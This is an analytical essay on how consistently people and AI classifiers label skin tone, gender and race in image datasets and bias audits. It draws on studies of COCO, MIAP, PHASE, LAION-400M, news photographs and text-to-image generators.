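Skin colour is easier to measure reliably with an instrument than by eye. In *Evaluating skin tone scales for dermatologic dataset labeling* (2025), repeated readings with a colorimeter, a device that measures colour on the skin, had an intraclass correlation of 0.98. Two people who rated patients in person on the Monk scale had a weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that gives partial credit for near misses, of 0.75. But an auditor with a web photograph can't use a colorimeter, and the lighting adds more error. According to Matias and colleagues,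 intense light can make someone with the darkest Monk tone look like tone 3.

Annotators also disagree about the boundaries between skin tones, as they do about the boundary of "White". In *Validity of two subjective skin tone scales and its implications* (2025), three annotators ranked patients from light to dark in similar orders, with a coefficient of 0.90 on the Fitzpatrick scale and 0.85 on the Monk scale, where 1 means identical rankings. But Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.41 on both scales. This suggests that the annotators largely agreed about who was darker but used different parts of the scale.

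Annotators find it no easier to agree on exact skin type than on race. The crowdworkers in Garcia and colleagues' study agreed less on Fitzpatrick type than on race. Without credit for near misses, the kappas for the dermatologists in Groh and colleagues' study would have been roughly 0.35 to 0.42, at best about what those crowdworkers reached for race.

Skin tone ratings do not require a list of races, and most disagreements are between neighbouring tones. This makes them useful for checking whether a system works less well on darker skin. But annotators still have to decide where one tone ends and the next begins, and a person's apparent race can still influence the ratings. An auditor who reports the share of people in each tone therefore needs to check, as with race labels, whether another group of annotators would produce the same shares.

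## Gender labels in everyday photographs

Annotators agree about gender more often than about skin tone. In *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning*, Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky (2021) had Mechanical Turk workers label the gender and skin tone of 28,315 people in COCO (Common Objects in Context), a widely used collection of everyday photographs. The workers reached no consensus on gender for 2.2% of the people, compared with 13.9% on whether someone's skin was "lighter" or "darker".

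The annotators were unsure of the gender of 26.6% of the people. In everyday photographs, people turn away, wear helmets or stand in the background, so an auditor has to decide who should get a gender label.

### The COCO labels

Zhao and colleagues used only people whose bounding boxes covered at least 5,500 pixels, because they could reasonably expect viewers to judge people of that size. Three workers labelled each person "male", "female" or "unsure". Each batch of 50 pictures included five whose labels five annotators had already agreed on, and workers could submit the batch only if they gave those pictures the same labels.

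A person got a gender label if most workers chose it and nobody chose the opposite one. Under this rule, 47.4% of the people were labeled male and 23.7% female. Contradictory labels were most common for children, people with hidden faces and people who departed from gender stereotypes, such as women with short hair. Zhao and colleagues do not give counts for these groups.

Of the people who got a gender label, 67% were labeled male. That share would fall to 49% if everyone in the "unsure" group were a woman and rise to 76% if everyone in it were a man. The people without a consensus could move the share by only about three points in total, so "unsure" labels create far more doubt about it than annotators disagreeing does.

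Because 63% of the workers were men, Zhao and colleagues checked whether workers of different genders disagreed more than workers of the same gender. The average difference between two workers' labels was 0.112 for mixed-gender pairs and 0.109 for same-gender pairs. The researchers concluded that a different workforce would have produced similar labels.

This test is not very sensitive to differences between male and female workers. Suppose men label an ambiguous person male 60% of the time and women do so 50% of the time. Two men would disagree 48% of the time, while two women, or a man and a woman, would disagree 50% of the time. An all-male workforce would label more people male than an all-female one, but the disagreement rates would barely differ. The result therefore makes a large effect of the workers' gender unlikely, but a modest one is still possible.

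### Labels taken from captions

Earlier researchers studying gender bias in COCO took gender labels from the image captions rather than asking anyone to label gender. They labelled each image "man" or "woman" according to which word appeared in its captions, and dropped images whose captions contained both. This method labelled 5,413 images.

To compare these labels with the crowd's, Zhao and colleagues needed one label per image, so they used the largest person's. If the second-largest person was of the opposite gender and more than half as large, they labelled the image "both" instead. The crowd and caption labels agreed on 66.3% of the 5,413 images and were opposite on 1.4%. For the other 32.3%, the crowd labels did not indicate a single gender, for example because the person was too small or the image showed people of different genders.

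The two methods agreed on 66.3% of images. About 96% of the mismatches were over whether the image should have a single gender label. When both methods named a gender, they named the same one about 98% of the time.

The crowd also labelled many images that were not labelled from their captions. The table covers every image that at least one method labelled with a single gender. Its counts are approximate and derived from the published figures.

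| Result | Images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Same gender from both | 3,591 | 28.7% |
| Opposite genders | 76 | 0.6% |
| Label from captions only | 1,750 | 13.9% |
| Label from the crowd only | 7,110 | 56.8% |

For about 71% of these images, only one of the two methods gave a label. An auditor who compared only the images that both methods labelled would report 98% agreement and miss nearly all the cases where the methods differed.

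Captions miss many people because their writers can call someone a "skier" or a "person", or use a gendered word that is not on the list. Unlike crowd workers, who were asked about gender, caption writers chose whether to mention it. Zhao and colleagues tried adding words such as "boy", "lady" and "men" to the list, excluding small figures, and requiring several captions to mention a gender. These changes increased both the number of correct labels and their accuracy, but every version still mislabelled or missed many images.

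### Why MIAP offers "unknown" but not "non-binary"

A classifier can also influence who gets a gender label, as it did in the original Open Images collection. The classifier proposed labels for each picture, people confirmed or rejected them, and annotators then drew boxes. For the training pictures, they drew boxes only for the most specific confirmed labels. If the classifier proposed "person" and "woman" for a wedding photograph but not "man", the bride got a box and the groom did not.

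Schumann and colleagues therefore had annotators draw a box around every person when they relabelled part of the collection to create MIAP (More Inclusive Annotations for People). In the training pictures, the number of people labelled feminine rose by 22% and the number labelled masculine by 11%, so the old procedure had missed proportionally more women.

MIAP's labels record perceived gender. In their instructions, Schumann and colleagues reminded annotators that norms of gender expression vary between cultures and over time, and that no single feature determines how a person's gender is perceived. For example, a person can look predominantly masculine while wearing jewellery, or predominantly feminine with short hair. They also showed annotators pictures that contradicted common stereotypes. This guidance could reduce contradictions like those Zhao and colleagues found for women with short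 hair, but the MIAP paper reports no agreement statistics that would show whether it did.

Annotators labelled the gender of 40% of the 454,331 people in MIAP as "unknown", compared with 27% "unsure" in COCO. MIAP's share is probably higher because it has no minimum size for a person in an image. In the released data, Schumann and colleagues also changed the gender of everyone labelled "young" to "unknown", as a precaution against the data's use in building gender classifiers. This could raise the share to as much as 46%.

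Annotators who can choose "unknown" but not "non-binary" do not have to guess at a gender identity that no picture can show. But they have no suitable label for a clearly visible person who looks neither predominantly masculine nor predominantly feminine. Such people may be labeled "unknown", along with blurred figures, people seen from behind and, in the released data, children. An auditor could not then pick them out using the gender labels alone.

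Poor visibility seems to explain many of the "unknown" labels. *How Technology Impacts and Compares to Humans in Socially Consequential Arenas* (2022) tested computer vision systems on MIAP and found that their error measure rose to 19.9% for people labelled "unknown" who were not labelled "young". The paper suggests these people's faces may have been small or partly hidden.

Giving the vision-language model InternVL2-8B a "nonbinary" option made little difference in *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025), where it used the label for only 332 of 5.7 million people in generated images. The researchers also inspected a sample of images in which the model had found nobody with a clear gender. Most showed people who were hidden, small or blurred, though some showed infants, body parts or nonhuman creatures.

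### Commercial classifiers and stated gender

Viewers can all agree on the gender of someone in a clear photograph and still be wrong. In *How Computers See Gender*, Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker (2019) tested commercial classifiers on photographs from Instagram users who had stated their gender in a hashtag. They collected 350 photographs for each of seven hashtags. Each photograph had to show a single face, at least 75% of it visible, without heavy filters or blurring, so poor visibility is unlikely to explain the results.

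The researchers ran the photographs through services from Amazon, Clarifai, IBM and Microsoft. All four returned one of two genders, and none could abstain. In an earlier check with stock photographs, Clarifai gave a young woman standing beside a statue a probability of 0.500002 for female and 0.49997 for male. A program that read only the final label would have recorded her as female, with no sign that the two scores were nearly equal.

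The table converts the published accuracy figures into the percentage of photographs that each service got wrong.

| Hashtag | Amazon | Clarifai | IBM | Microsoft | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| #woman | 0.6 | 4.9 | 1.4 | 0.0 | 1.7 |
| #man | 4.6 | 1.7 | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| #transwoman | 9.4 | 22.6 | 5.7 | 12.9 | 12.7 |
| #transman | 38.3 | 24.0 | 28.6 | 27.1 | 29.5 |
| #nonbinary, #genderqueer, #agender | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

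The first two rows are the closest the study comes to error rates for cisgender people, whose gender matches the one assigned to them at birth. But Scheuerman and colleagues warn that some transgender people also use just #man or #woman. The researchers calculated the last row instead of measuring it, because a service that returns only "male" or "female" cannot correctly classify someone who is neither.

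Microsoft is described in the paper's text as the most accurate service for trans men, but the paper's table shows that Clarifai was. With 350 photographs, the three-point difference between the two services could easily be chance, but the gap between the error rates of 2.4% for #man and 29.5% for #transman is far too large for that.

Scheuerman and colleagues suspect that the services' training pictures included few transgender people and showed less variety among men than among women, but they could not check this without access to the training data. Error rates may be higher in the sample than for transgender people in general, because someone who never mentions being transgender online would not use the hashtags.

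Overall accuracy figures would barely reflect these errors. Suppose 0.5% of the people in a sample are trans men, 0.5% are trans women, and the average error rates in the table apply. The overall error rate would be about 2.2%, compared with 2.1% for a sample with no transgender people.

As with race, a classifier can match human perception perfectly and still be wrong about how people identify. If annotators see 30 of 100 trans men as women, a classifier that gives the same answers will be wrong about the same 30 men. If annotators have only two options, every label for a non-binary person is wrong, however closely the classifier matches the annotators.

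Some of the services' errors must have had other causes. On the trans men's photographs, Amazon was right 216 times and Clarifai 266 times, so they gave different answers for at least 50 of the 350 men. If most viewers agreed on the perceived gender of each of those men, one of the two services disagreed with them each time. Microsoft also classified a bearded trans man as female, although most viewers would probably have seen a man. According to the University of Colorado Boulder's *facial recognition software has gender problem* (2019), two systems disagreed about the gender of Scheuerman, who is a man.

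Scheuerman and colleagues did not ask people to label the same photographs, so we cannot tell how much of the 29.5% error rate for trans men comes from photographs that people would also mislabel and how much from failures of the software.

The services may have changed a good deal since 2019, so these error rates may be out of date. *Fairness through Feedback* (2025) still reproduces the 2019 results as its evidence on transgender people. *How Technology Impacts and Compares to Humans in Socially Consequential Arenas* also used a dataset whose subjects had reported their own gender, but only two identified outside the two usual categories, too few to support a conclusion.

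### Vision-language models when gender is hidden

A model that writes text can avoid gender by calling someone "a person", unless the auditor's question rules this out. In *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (May 2026), Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji compared questions that allow a neutral answer with questions that don't. They used an image generator to make 60 pictures of faceless or obscured workers for each of 15 occupations. One person checked every picture and discarded any with visible signs of gender.

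The researchers tested four open models with seven or eight billion parameters. When asked to describe what the person was doing, three almost never mentioned gender. The fourth, LLaVA, sometimes did, usually describing the person as male. It described 80% of the delivery drivers and 57% of the cleaners as men.

The answers changed when the researchers asked the models for a one-word guess, "male" or "female". The table shows the percentage of "male" answers for nine of the occupations and the percentage of US workers in each occupation who are women.

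| Occupation | Women in the workforce | Qwen2-VL | Qwen2.5-VL | LLaVA | InternVL2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighter | 5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Pilot | 7 | 63 | 58 | 88 | 88 |
| Scientist | 49 | 88 | 88 | 98 | 98 |
| Cleaner | 86 | 98 | 98 | 98 | 98 |
| Nurse | 87 | 33 | 35 | 58 | 47 |
| Hairdresser | 92 | 88 | 88 | 97 | 92 |
| Babysitter | 93 | 72 | 72 | 97 | 83 |
| Preschool teacher | 97 | 40 | 47 | 73 | 53 |
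| Makeup artist | 98 | 12 | 20 | 40 | 12 |

On average across the 15 occupations, the models answered "male" for 76% to 88% of the pictures, although men make up an average of about 42% of the workers in those occupations. Occupational stereotypes alone cannot explain this, because they should have produced mostly "female" answers for hairdressers and cleaners.

The models did associate some of these pictures with women. Marin-Llobet and colleagues compared the models' internal representations of the pictures with lists of male and female words. In the middle layers, the representations for florists, hairdressers and preschool teachers were closer to the female words, but the models still usually answered "male". When the researchers removed a gender-related component from a middle layer of Qwen2-VL, "female" answers for nurses fell from 65% to 30%. The female associations therefore affected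 the answers, but in most occupations, whatever led the models to answer "male" had a stronger effect.

The researchers call this a male default. The commercial services of 2019 did not show the same tendency, as they labeled trans men female more often than they labeled trans women male. However, those services classified images of clear faces, while the newer models labeled images with no visible faces.

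It is also unclear how ambiguous the pictures were. The image generator may have drawn many workers with broad shoulders or other features more typical of men, and one person could have missed such cues. If so, some of the "male" answers were reasonable guesses. Clothing colour also had an effect, as changing a nurse's scrubs from blue to pink more than doubled the strength of one model's internal female association.

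Marin-Llobet and colleagues repeated part of the study with real photographs of construction workers and nurses. They report that the answers closely matched those for the generated pictures, but they used only one model and ten photographs per condition, and the "nurse" photographs included doctors.

The study does not report asking people to guess the gender of the same figures, so it cannot measure human–classifier agreement. Marin-Llobet and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people also tend to imagine a generic person as male. Human annotators who had to choose a gender might therefore agree with the models because both default to male. If the annotators could answer "unsure", as the COCO workers could, many probably would. Giving the same pictures to people and models, with and without that option, would show how much of the agreement came from forcing an answer.

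Defaulting to male when a person's gender is unclear could make a balanced dataset look unbalanced. Suppose human annotators can identify the gender of 73% of the people pictured, and half of those are men and half are women. If a model matches all of those human labels but labels 80% of the remaining people male, it would label 58% of everyone pictured male.

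## Race labels in web and news images

Annotators who agree on a person's gender often disagree about that person's race. Garcia and colleagues measured agreement in PHASE (Perceived Human Annotations for Social Evaluation), a set of labels they collected for Google's Conceptual Captions dataset. Fleiss's kappa was 0.89 for gender, 0.44 for age (in five bands), 0.41 for race, 0.37 for emotion and 0.24 for skin type (in six categories).

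In PHASE, about one person in ten has no race label because no two workers gave the same answer. These missing labels could considerably change the size of the small groups, since every category except White has at most about 10% of the people, and the smallest has 0.6%. They have little effect on the White share, which is 62.5%.

Garcia and colleagues suspect that the workers agreed more on race because their backgrounds were similar. Most of the 84 workers were American, 20% came from India, and no other country had a sizeable share. Only 14% gave their own skin type as one of the three darkest. The researchers published each worker's answers, along with their age, gender, nationality and skin type, so others can check whether two Americans agree more often than an American and an Indian.

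### How LAION-400M got its race labels

Girrbach and colleagues labelled more than 5,000 times as many people as PHASE contains. A detection program, YOLO11, first drew boxes around the people in each picture. The researchers kept every box with a confidence of at least 25%, because they preferred a few false detections to missed people. One annotator checked 200 pictures and found that 10% had a box around something other than a person and 7.5% had at least one person without a box.

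The researchers then discarded boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels, which left 199,931,986 people. To choose this limit, they shrank 1,286 crops from PHASE step by step and looked for the smallest size at which a vision-language model's gender labels still matched the human ones at a kappa above 0.8. Race is harder to judge than gender, so a limit based on gender probably kept many people whose race nobody could make out.

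To find training examples for a race classifier, Girrbach and colleagues searched the captions for country names and ethnic terms, such as "Brazil" or "Chicana" for Latino, and took a million people per category from the matching pictures. Three vision-language models (InternVL3-2B, Phi-3.5-Vision and LLaVA-1.6-7B) then labelled each person with a race or as "unclear". The researchers shuffled the answer options for every picture so that a model's tendency to pick the first one could not favour a particular race. They kept a person as an example only if all three models gave the same race and it matched the caption.

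Of the million candidates for "Black", 33.5% passed this filter, compared with 2.7% of those for "Latino". The captions may explain part of the gap, since a picture captioned "Mexico" may show a foreign tourist or a Mexican who looks White to most viewers. The low rate therefore does not directly measure how often the models disagreed about Latino faces.

The researchers took 25,000 examples of each race and 25,000 people whom all three models had labeled "unclear". They used 80% of these to train a version of SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, and divided the rest between validation and testing. The "Latino" sample included nearly all of the 26,809 people who had passed the filter.

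The filter probably also made the test easier, because the only Latino examples in it were the few candidates that three models had all recognised as Latino. The classifier's F1 score combines the share of its labels for a category that are right with the share of that category's members it finds. Its score for Latino was 0.91, close to the 0.92 for Black and higher than the 0.87 for East Asian and 0.84 for Southeast Asian. In the FairFace and dating studies, Latino faces were harder for both people and models to classify.

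The trained classifier then labelled about 28% of all 199,931,986 people White, roughly four times as many as it labelled Black, and more than half "unclear". Girrbach and colleagues suspect that the true White share is higher, because the classifier labelled White people in the test pictures "unclear" more often than it did people in other groups. However, its scores for "Black" and "unclear" tended to rise and fall together across the whole collection, which could mean that it also missed many Black people. With so many people labelled "unclear", either error could change the shares noticeably.

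### Where the classifier and the annotators disagreed

On the 648 hand-labelled pictures, kappa for race was 0.638 between the classifier and the annotators and 0.654 between the two annotators. The classifier and the annotators often disagreed about who was White, Latino or Middle Eastern, and about who was East Asian or Southeast Asian. The two annotators often disagreed with each other about the same groups, and also about who was Black or Latino and who was Middle Eastern or South Asian.

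This similarity suggests that many of the classifier's mismatches come from unclear boundaries between categories, but it doesn't show that the classifier and the annotators had trouble with the same pictures. White–Latino confusion would appear in both comparisons if, for example, the annotators disagreed about 20 people who look partly White and partly Latino, while the classifier mislabeled as Latino 20 others whom both annotators considered plainly White.

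The classifier never labelled someone male when an annotator had labelled them female, or the reverse. They disagreed about gender when the classifier chose "male" or "female" and an annotator chose "unclear" or "mixed", the label for a box containing people of different genders. The classifier sometimes relied on clothing when most of the person was hidden. The annotators also paid more attention to small figures in the background.

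The classifier named a gender for some pictures where people abstained, but it answered "unclear" for race more often than people did. An auditor who compared only the pictures for which both people and the classifier gave a definite answer would miss these differences and report perfect agreement on gender.

The three vision-language models also disagreed about when to abstain. Their Fleiss's kappa was 0.735 on three million crops, with the same four gender options. Girrbach and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement over "male" and "female" to the lack of a clear standard for what counts as a visible sign of gender. LLaVA hardly ever answered "mixed", so the researchers replaced it with another model for that category and accepted some labels on which only two models agreed.

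The gender classifier matched 97% of the labels on its own test pictures and 95% of those in PHASE, but only 90% in FACET, another dataset with human labels. Several other models also differed from FACET's labels for 10% to 13% of people. After looking at examples, Girrbach and colleagues concluded that about 10% of FACET's gender labels are probably wrong. Some of the examples support this, but different models can make the same mistakes. New annotators who had not seen FACET's labels or the models' could settle which explanation is better.

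### Human–human agreement as a yardstick

A kappa of 0.638 is hard to judge on its own because, if people disagree about race, even a careful new annotator will not match them all. Girrbach and colleagues therefore compared the classifier's agreement with people to people's agreement with one another. If the classifier agrees with each annotator about as often as another person would, an auditor can use it in place of a person with little loss of agreement. This would not make its labels valid, since the classifier may share people's mistakes.

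Other researchers have made the same comparison and got different results. In *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026), two members of the research team and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash sorted 300 generated images into five racial groups. The kappa between the two researchers' labels was 0.786, and the average kappa between Gemini's labels and theirs was 0.715. Gemini tended to label people Hispanic when the researchers labeled them White. The two researchers also disagreed considerably with each other over who looked Hispanic.

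In *Racial bias, colorism, and overcorrection* (2025), the FairFace classifier agreed with one human rater more closely than the two raters agreed with each other. Its kappa was 0.948 with that rater and 0.888 with the other, while the raters' kappa with each other was 0.892. The task was only to separate Black from non-Black people. It did not require distinguishing between White, Latino and Middle Eastern people or between East and Southeast Asian people, where much of the disagreement over LAION-400M arose.

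None of these comparisons includes a rule for deciding whether a classifier agrees closely enough with human annotators. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes one for language models that label text or images. The test requires at least three annotators and 50 to 100 items. The researcher leaves out one annotator at a time and checks whether the model or that annotator better matches the rest.

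Suppose three annotators label a face Latino, Latino and White, and the model labels it Latino. When the researcher leaves out the third annotator, the model matches both remaining labels and the third annotator matches neither, so the model wins. When the researcher leaves out the first, the model and the first annotator each match one remaining label, so they tie.

The researcher does this for every item and calculates how often the model did at least as well as each annotator, and vice versa. A significance test then compares the two rates, with a small advantage given to the model because its labels are cheaper. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the annotators.

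Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) explain in *AltRA-Test* that this test requires the same annotators to label every item. If so, it is unsuitable for PHASE. Their version needs only three or more labels per item, from any annotators. It repeatedly draws a random sample of items and a panel of human labels for each, then replaces one label in each panel with the model's. The model passes if agreement in the mixed panels is not much lower than in the all-human panels.

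By default, the test allows a model to increase disagreement by at most a tenth, so agreement on PHASE's race labels could fall from 0.41 to about 0.35. Omar and colleagues tried 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations with a standard prompt, and in 95 with the best prompt for each. About 100 items were often enough for the test.

A model can pass this test by matching the majority of annotators while disagreeing with a smaller group. Omar and colleagues suggest running the test separately for each group when that matters. In PHASE, for example, a model might match the American workers well enough to pass even if the Indian workers labeled many faces differently.

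### How strong the LAION-400M comparison is

Girrbach and colleagues had only two annotators, too few for either test. Their two kappas are nearly equal, but these don't show how often the classifier's label differed from one that both annotators chose.

If the eight race labels, including "unclear", were about equally common in the sample, the two annotators agreed with each other on about 70 of every 100 pictures, and the classifier matched each of them on about 68, on average. On the 30 pictures where the annotators disagreed, the classifier could match only one of them, so these pictures add at most 15 to its average. At least 53 matches must therefore come from the 70 pictures on which the annotators agreed, so the classifier could have contradicted both annotators on as few as 2 of those pictures or as many as 17. If the number is near 17, many of the classifier's errors have little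 to do with ambiguous faces. Publishing the number would show whether this is the case.

Girrbach and colleagues also give no interval for the difference of 0.016 between the kappas. Under the same assumptions, the margin of error is at most about 0.04, so the classifier's kappa might be as much as 0.06 below the annotators' or slightly above it.

This margin covers only random variation in which images were sampled. A different pair of annotators might have shifted the result further. In the Black and non-Black comparison, the same classifier's kappa was 0.06 higher with one annotator than with the other.

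If a third annotator had agreed with the first two as well as they agreed with each other, replacing one of the three with the classifier would have lowered agreement by about 0.01. Omar and colleagues' default would have allowed a drop of about 0.035, so the classifier would probably have passed their test, though perhaps narrowly.

The sample is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to count people. The researchers chose pictures by the classifier's labels, so rare labels are well represented. That works well for measuring how often a label such as "Latino" is right, but not for finding Latino people whom the classifier put in a much larger category.

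The classifier labelled about 56 million people White. If annotators would call 2% of them Latino, for example, the Latino count would miss 1.1 million people. In a sample divided equally among eight labels, 81 pictures would be labelled White, and annotators would call only one or two of them Latino.

Both kappas also measure agreement only within the sample. "White" and "unclear" together account for more than three quarters of the people in LAION-400M, but only a quarter of an evenly divided sample. Girrbach and colleagues could estimate agreement for the whole collection by weighting each label's results by its share.

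The training data may also have affected the boundaries between categories. The researchers trained the classifier only on pictures where three models agreed about the person, and left out 16,676 where they disagreed. The classifier therefore had few examples of people who could belong to two categories. A face that could be seen as White or Latino may resemble neither set of examples, which could be one reason the classifier returned "unclear" more often than people did.

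### Five coders and the news images

*A Longitudinal Analysis of Racial and Gender Bias* (Ibrahim, AlDahoul and colleagues, 2024) used more annotators but compared the classifier with them differently. It examined about 123,000 pictures of people from articles on food, travel, sport and the arts published on the New York Times and Fox News websites between 2012 and 2022.

Ibrahim and colleagues trained their own race classifier on FairFace. Two neural networks each turn a face into a list of numbers. Another program converts each list into a probability for every race, and the classifier averages the two sets of probabilities to choose a label. On 10,954 FairFace faces, the classifier matched 75% of the labels, compared with 72% for FairFace's own network. Its F1 score was 0.88 for Black faces and 0.60 for Latino faces. For the news pictures, the researchers merged East and Southeast Asian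 into one category, which removed a common source of confusion.

Five coders checked the classifiers on 200 news pictures per group. The table shows how well the coders agreed with one another and how well the classifiers matched the coders' majority label.

| Label | Alpha among coders | Accuracy | Kappa | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.90 | 98% | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Age | 0.62 | 86% | 0.83 | 0.86 |
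| Race | 0.62 | 70% | 0.65 | 0.73 |

The race classifier's kappa of 0.65 is slightly higher than the coders' alpha of 0.62, but this doesn't show that the classifier agreed with people better than they agreed with one another. Alpha compares individual coders, while the kappa compares the classifier with the majority answer of five coders. Individual slips tend to cancel out in a majority, so another human coder would also usually match the majority more often than they would match a single coder.

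How often a sixth coder would match the majority depends on where the coders disagreed. An alpha of 0.62 means two coders gave the same race label to about 68% of the pictures. A sixth coder would match the majority about 68% of the time if the coders agreed on every clear face and split evenly on the rest, or about 80% of the time if their disagreements were spread evenly over all the faces. The classifier's 70% is near the bottom of this range, so it probably did worse than a person would have.

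The coders' alpha was also 0.62 for age, but the age classifier matched their majority for 86% of the pictures. Low agreement among coders therefore does not by itself limit a classifier's accuracy to 70%, although the comparison is loose because age bands, unlike races, have an order.

Ibrahim and colleagues have labels from five coders, so they could compare each coder with the majority of the other four, then compare the classifier with the same majorities. This would show whether 70% is a normal human score or a poor one. Their verbal descriptions of agreement don't help, as they call an alpha of 0.62 "strong" and a kappa of 0.65 "moderate".

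The race scores imply chance agreement of about 14%, roughly what a check with equal numbers of six races would produce. But most people in the news pictures looked White, so errors on White faces affect the study's counts more than its check. On FairFace, the classifier put 20% of the White faces in other categories. If 85 of 100 people in a set of news pictures looked White and the same error rate applied, the classifier would put 17 of them in other groups, more than the 15 people who belong there.

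Such errors make minorities seem more common than they are, so they cannot explain the study's finding that minorities are under-represented. But they could account for much of a small group's apparent size. They would also tend to shrink differences between the two outlets if the classifier makes the same errors on both outlets' pictures. The study's significance tests do not allow for labelling errors, so differences in the Latino share are the least reliable. The difference in sport, where Black people appear in 33% of Fox News pictures and 25% of New York Times pictures, is more convincing because the classifier recognised Black faces best.

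## Gender detectors tested on generated images

Auditors of image generators often use a classifier to count men and women, and some report that it agrees with human annotators 98% or 99% of the time. In *Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?*, Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested seven such classifiers, which they call detectors, on the same 6,000 generated images. The detector that was most accurate on the images it labelled gave the worst estimates of the generators' bias.

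### How people labelled the images

Three openly available generators made the images: Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), Stable Diffusion 3 Medium (SD3) and Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0. Each made 20 images for each of 100 prompts, such as "a photo of one real person who is a lawyer". Forty prompts named a profession, 30 a personality trait, and the rest an activity, an object or a place.

Three of the researchers used 150 images to agree on labelling rules. Two annotators then independently labelled every image as male, female or "low-quality". They used "low-quality" when they could not tell the gender, for example because the image showed several people, nobody, or someone with a hidden or blurred face. They could also choose "others" for cases outside the rules, such as a non-binary person.

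Cohen's kappa between the annotators was 0.86. Given the final mix of labels, they must have agreed on about 93% of the images, which left roughly 440 to discuss. If they still disagreed after discussion, they labelled the image low-quality. The table shows the final labels as percentages.

| Generator | Gender unclear | Male | Female |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 18.30 | 68.80 | 12.90 |
| SD3 | 7.20 | 72.80 | 20.00 |
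| Dreamlike | 11.95 | 48.90 | 39.15 |
| All | 12.48 | 63.50 | 24.02 |

Lyu and colleagues measured the detectors' accuracy only on images with a clear gender. Images with unresolved disagreements counted as unclear, so the hardest images do not affect the accuracy figures.

The share of unclear images depends on the prompts and the labelling rules as well as the generator. *Beyond the Prompt* (2025) labelled 15,000 images from six generators by hand and replaced only 68, which showed either no person or both men and women. It kept images of people in surgical masks and decided their gender by majority vote. Even if SDXL, one of the six generators, had made all 68 replaced images, they would be less than 3% of its images, compared with the 18.3% that Lyu and colleagues' annotators found unclear.

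### The bias score

Lyu and colleagues used two scores. The prompt bias score is the number of men minus the number of women, divided by the number of clear images. It ranges from −1 (only women) to 1 (only men). For example, a prompt that gives 8 men, 11 women and one unclear image scores (8 − 11) / 19, or −0.16, which is the published score for SDXL's singers.

The model bias score ignores the direction and averages the size of the imbalance over all the prompts:

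model bias score = average of |men − women| / (men + women)

The singers add 0.16 to the sum for SDXL. With the human labels, the model bias score was 0.752 for SDXL, 0.730 for SD3 and 0.631 for Dreamlike.

This score measures how one-sided the images for each prompt are, not whether the generator makes more men than women overall. A generator that drew every chef as a man and every nurse as a woman could produce equal numbers of men and women and still score 1. With 20 images per prompt, a perfectly fair generator would score about 0.18 on average rather than 0, because most prompts would not split exactly ten to ten by chance.

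### Seven detectors on the same images

Three of the detectors use CLIP. The plain version always chooses either a male or a female phrase. CLIP-Prob comes from *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023). It discards images without a detectable face, then those for which CLIP's probability for the chosen gender is below 0.9. CLIP-Uncertain discards images that look more like an object than a person and adds a third phrase for a person of uncertain gender.

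BLIP-2 is a vision-language model that answers in text. The other three detectors are built to classify people: the FairFace classifier, the commercial service Face++, and MiVOLO, which estimates age and gender after a program has located the person.

In the table, "clear kept" (recall) is the percentage of clear images that the detector labelled, and "unclear removed" is the percentage of unclear images it rejected. Accuracy covers only the clear images it labelled. The last three columns show the percentage by which the detector's model bias score was above or below the score from human labels. The last row is a detector that Lyu and colleagues built.

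| Detector | Clear kept | Unclear removed | Accuracy | SDXL | SD3 | Dreamlike |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 100.0 | 0.0 | 95.5 | −8.8 | −4.0 | −4.9 |
| CLIP-Prob | 19.1 | 98.1 | 98.2 | +9.0 | +8.8 | +27.0 |
| CLIP-Uncertain | 66.2 | 45.1 | 78.3 | +8.1 | +4.7 | +13.8 |
| BLIP-2 | 63.7 | 38.3 | 96.6 | +5.9 | +3.4 | +4.9 |
| Face++ | 97.9 | 71.2 | 91.6 | +2.1 | none | −5.9 |
| MiVOLO | 98.9 | 15.0 | 94.0 | +0.9 | −1.9 | −2.9 |
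| FairFace | 98.4 | 71.6 | 95.8 | +1.5 | −0.6 | −5.6 |
| CLIP-Enhance | 97.5 | 82.9 | 97.1 | +0.5 | −1.2 | −0.5 |

CLIP-Prob kept only 19.06% of the clear images. It matched the human label for 98.2% of those, but it overstated Dreamlike's bias by 26.95%. An auditor using it would have ranked Dreamlike as more biased than SD3, although SD3 is more biased according to the human labels.

Lyu and colleagues conclude that none of the seven detectors measures bias accurately. MiVOLO's scores were all within 3% of the human ones, but this was partly luck. Labelling a woman as a man raises the score of a mostly male prompt and lowers that of a mostly female one, so mistakes can cancel out in the average. On single prompts, MiVOLO's score differed from the human one by an average of 0.07 to 0.21, depending on the generator, compared with 0.05 to 0.11 for FairFace.

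The paper also states that CLIP's error was seven times FairFace's. This is true for SD3's images, but for Dreamlike's, CLIP's error was slightly smaller than FairFace's.

### Why filtering mattered more than classification

CLIP-Prob kept about 1,000 of the 6,000 images, or three to four per prompt for each generator. Such small numbers make any generator look more biased. With three images for a prompt, the images can only split three to none or two to one, so the prompt's score is either 1 or 0.33. Even a perfectly fair generator would average 0.5.

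The published prompt scores allow a rough estimate of the effect of keeping so few images per prompt. If CLIP-Prob had kept three or four clear images per prompt at random, Dreamlike's expected score would have risen from 0.63 to between 0.70 and 0.75. Its actual score with CLIP-Prob was 0.80, so the small number of images could account for about half of the overstatement or more. The rest may come from which images CLIP-Prob kept, for example if the 0.9 threshold favoured people who looked typically male or female.

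The 27% error does not apply to Seshadri and colleagues' own study, because they generated 500 images for each occupation and prompt. Even if their filter had kept only 19% of those, about 95 would have remained, enough that a fair generator would score only about 0.08 by chance. Two of their four prompts also asked for a face or a portrait, so their filter may have kept a larger share of images than it did in Lyu and colleagues' test.

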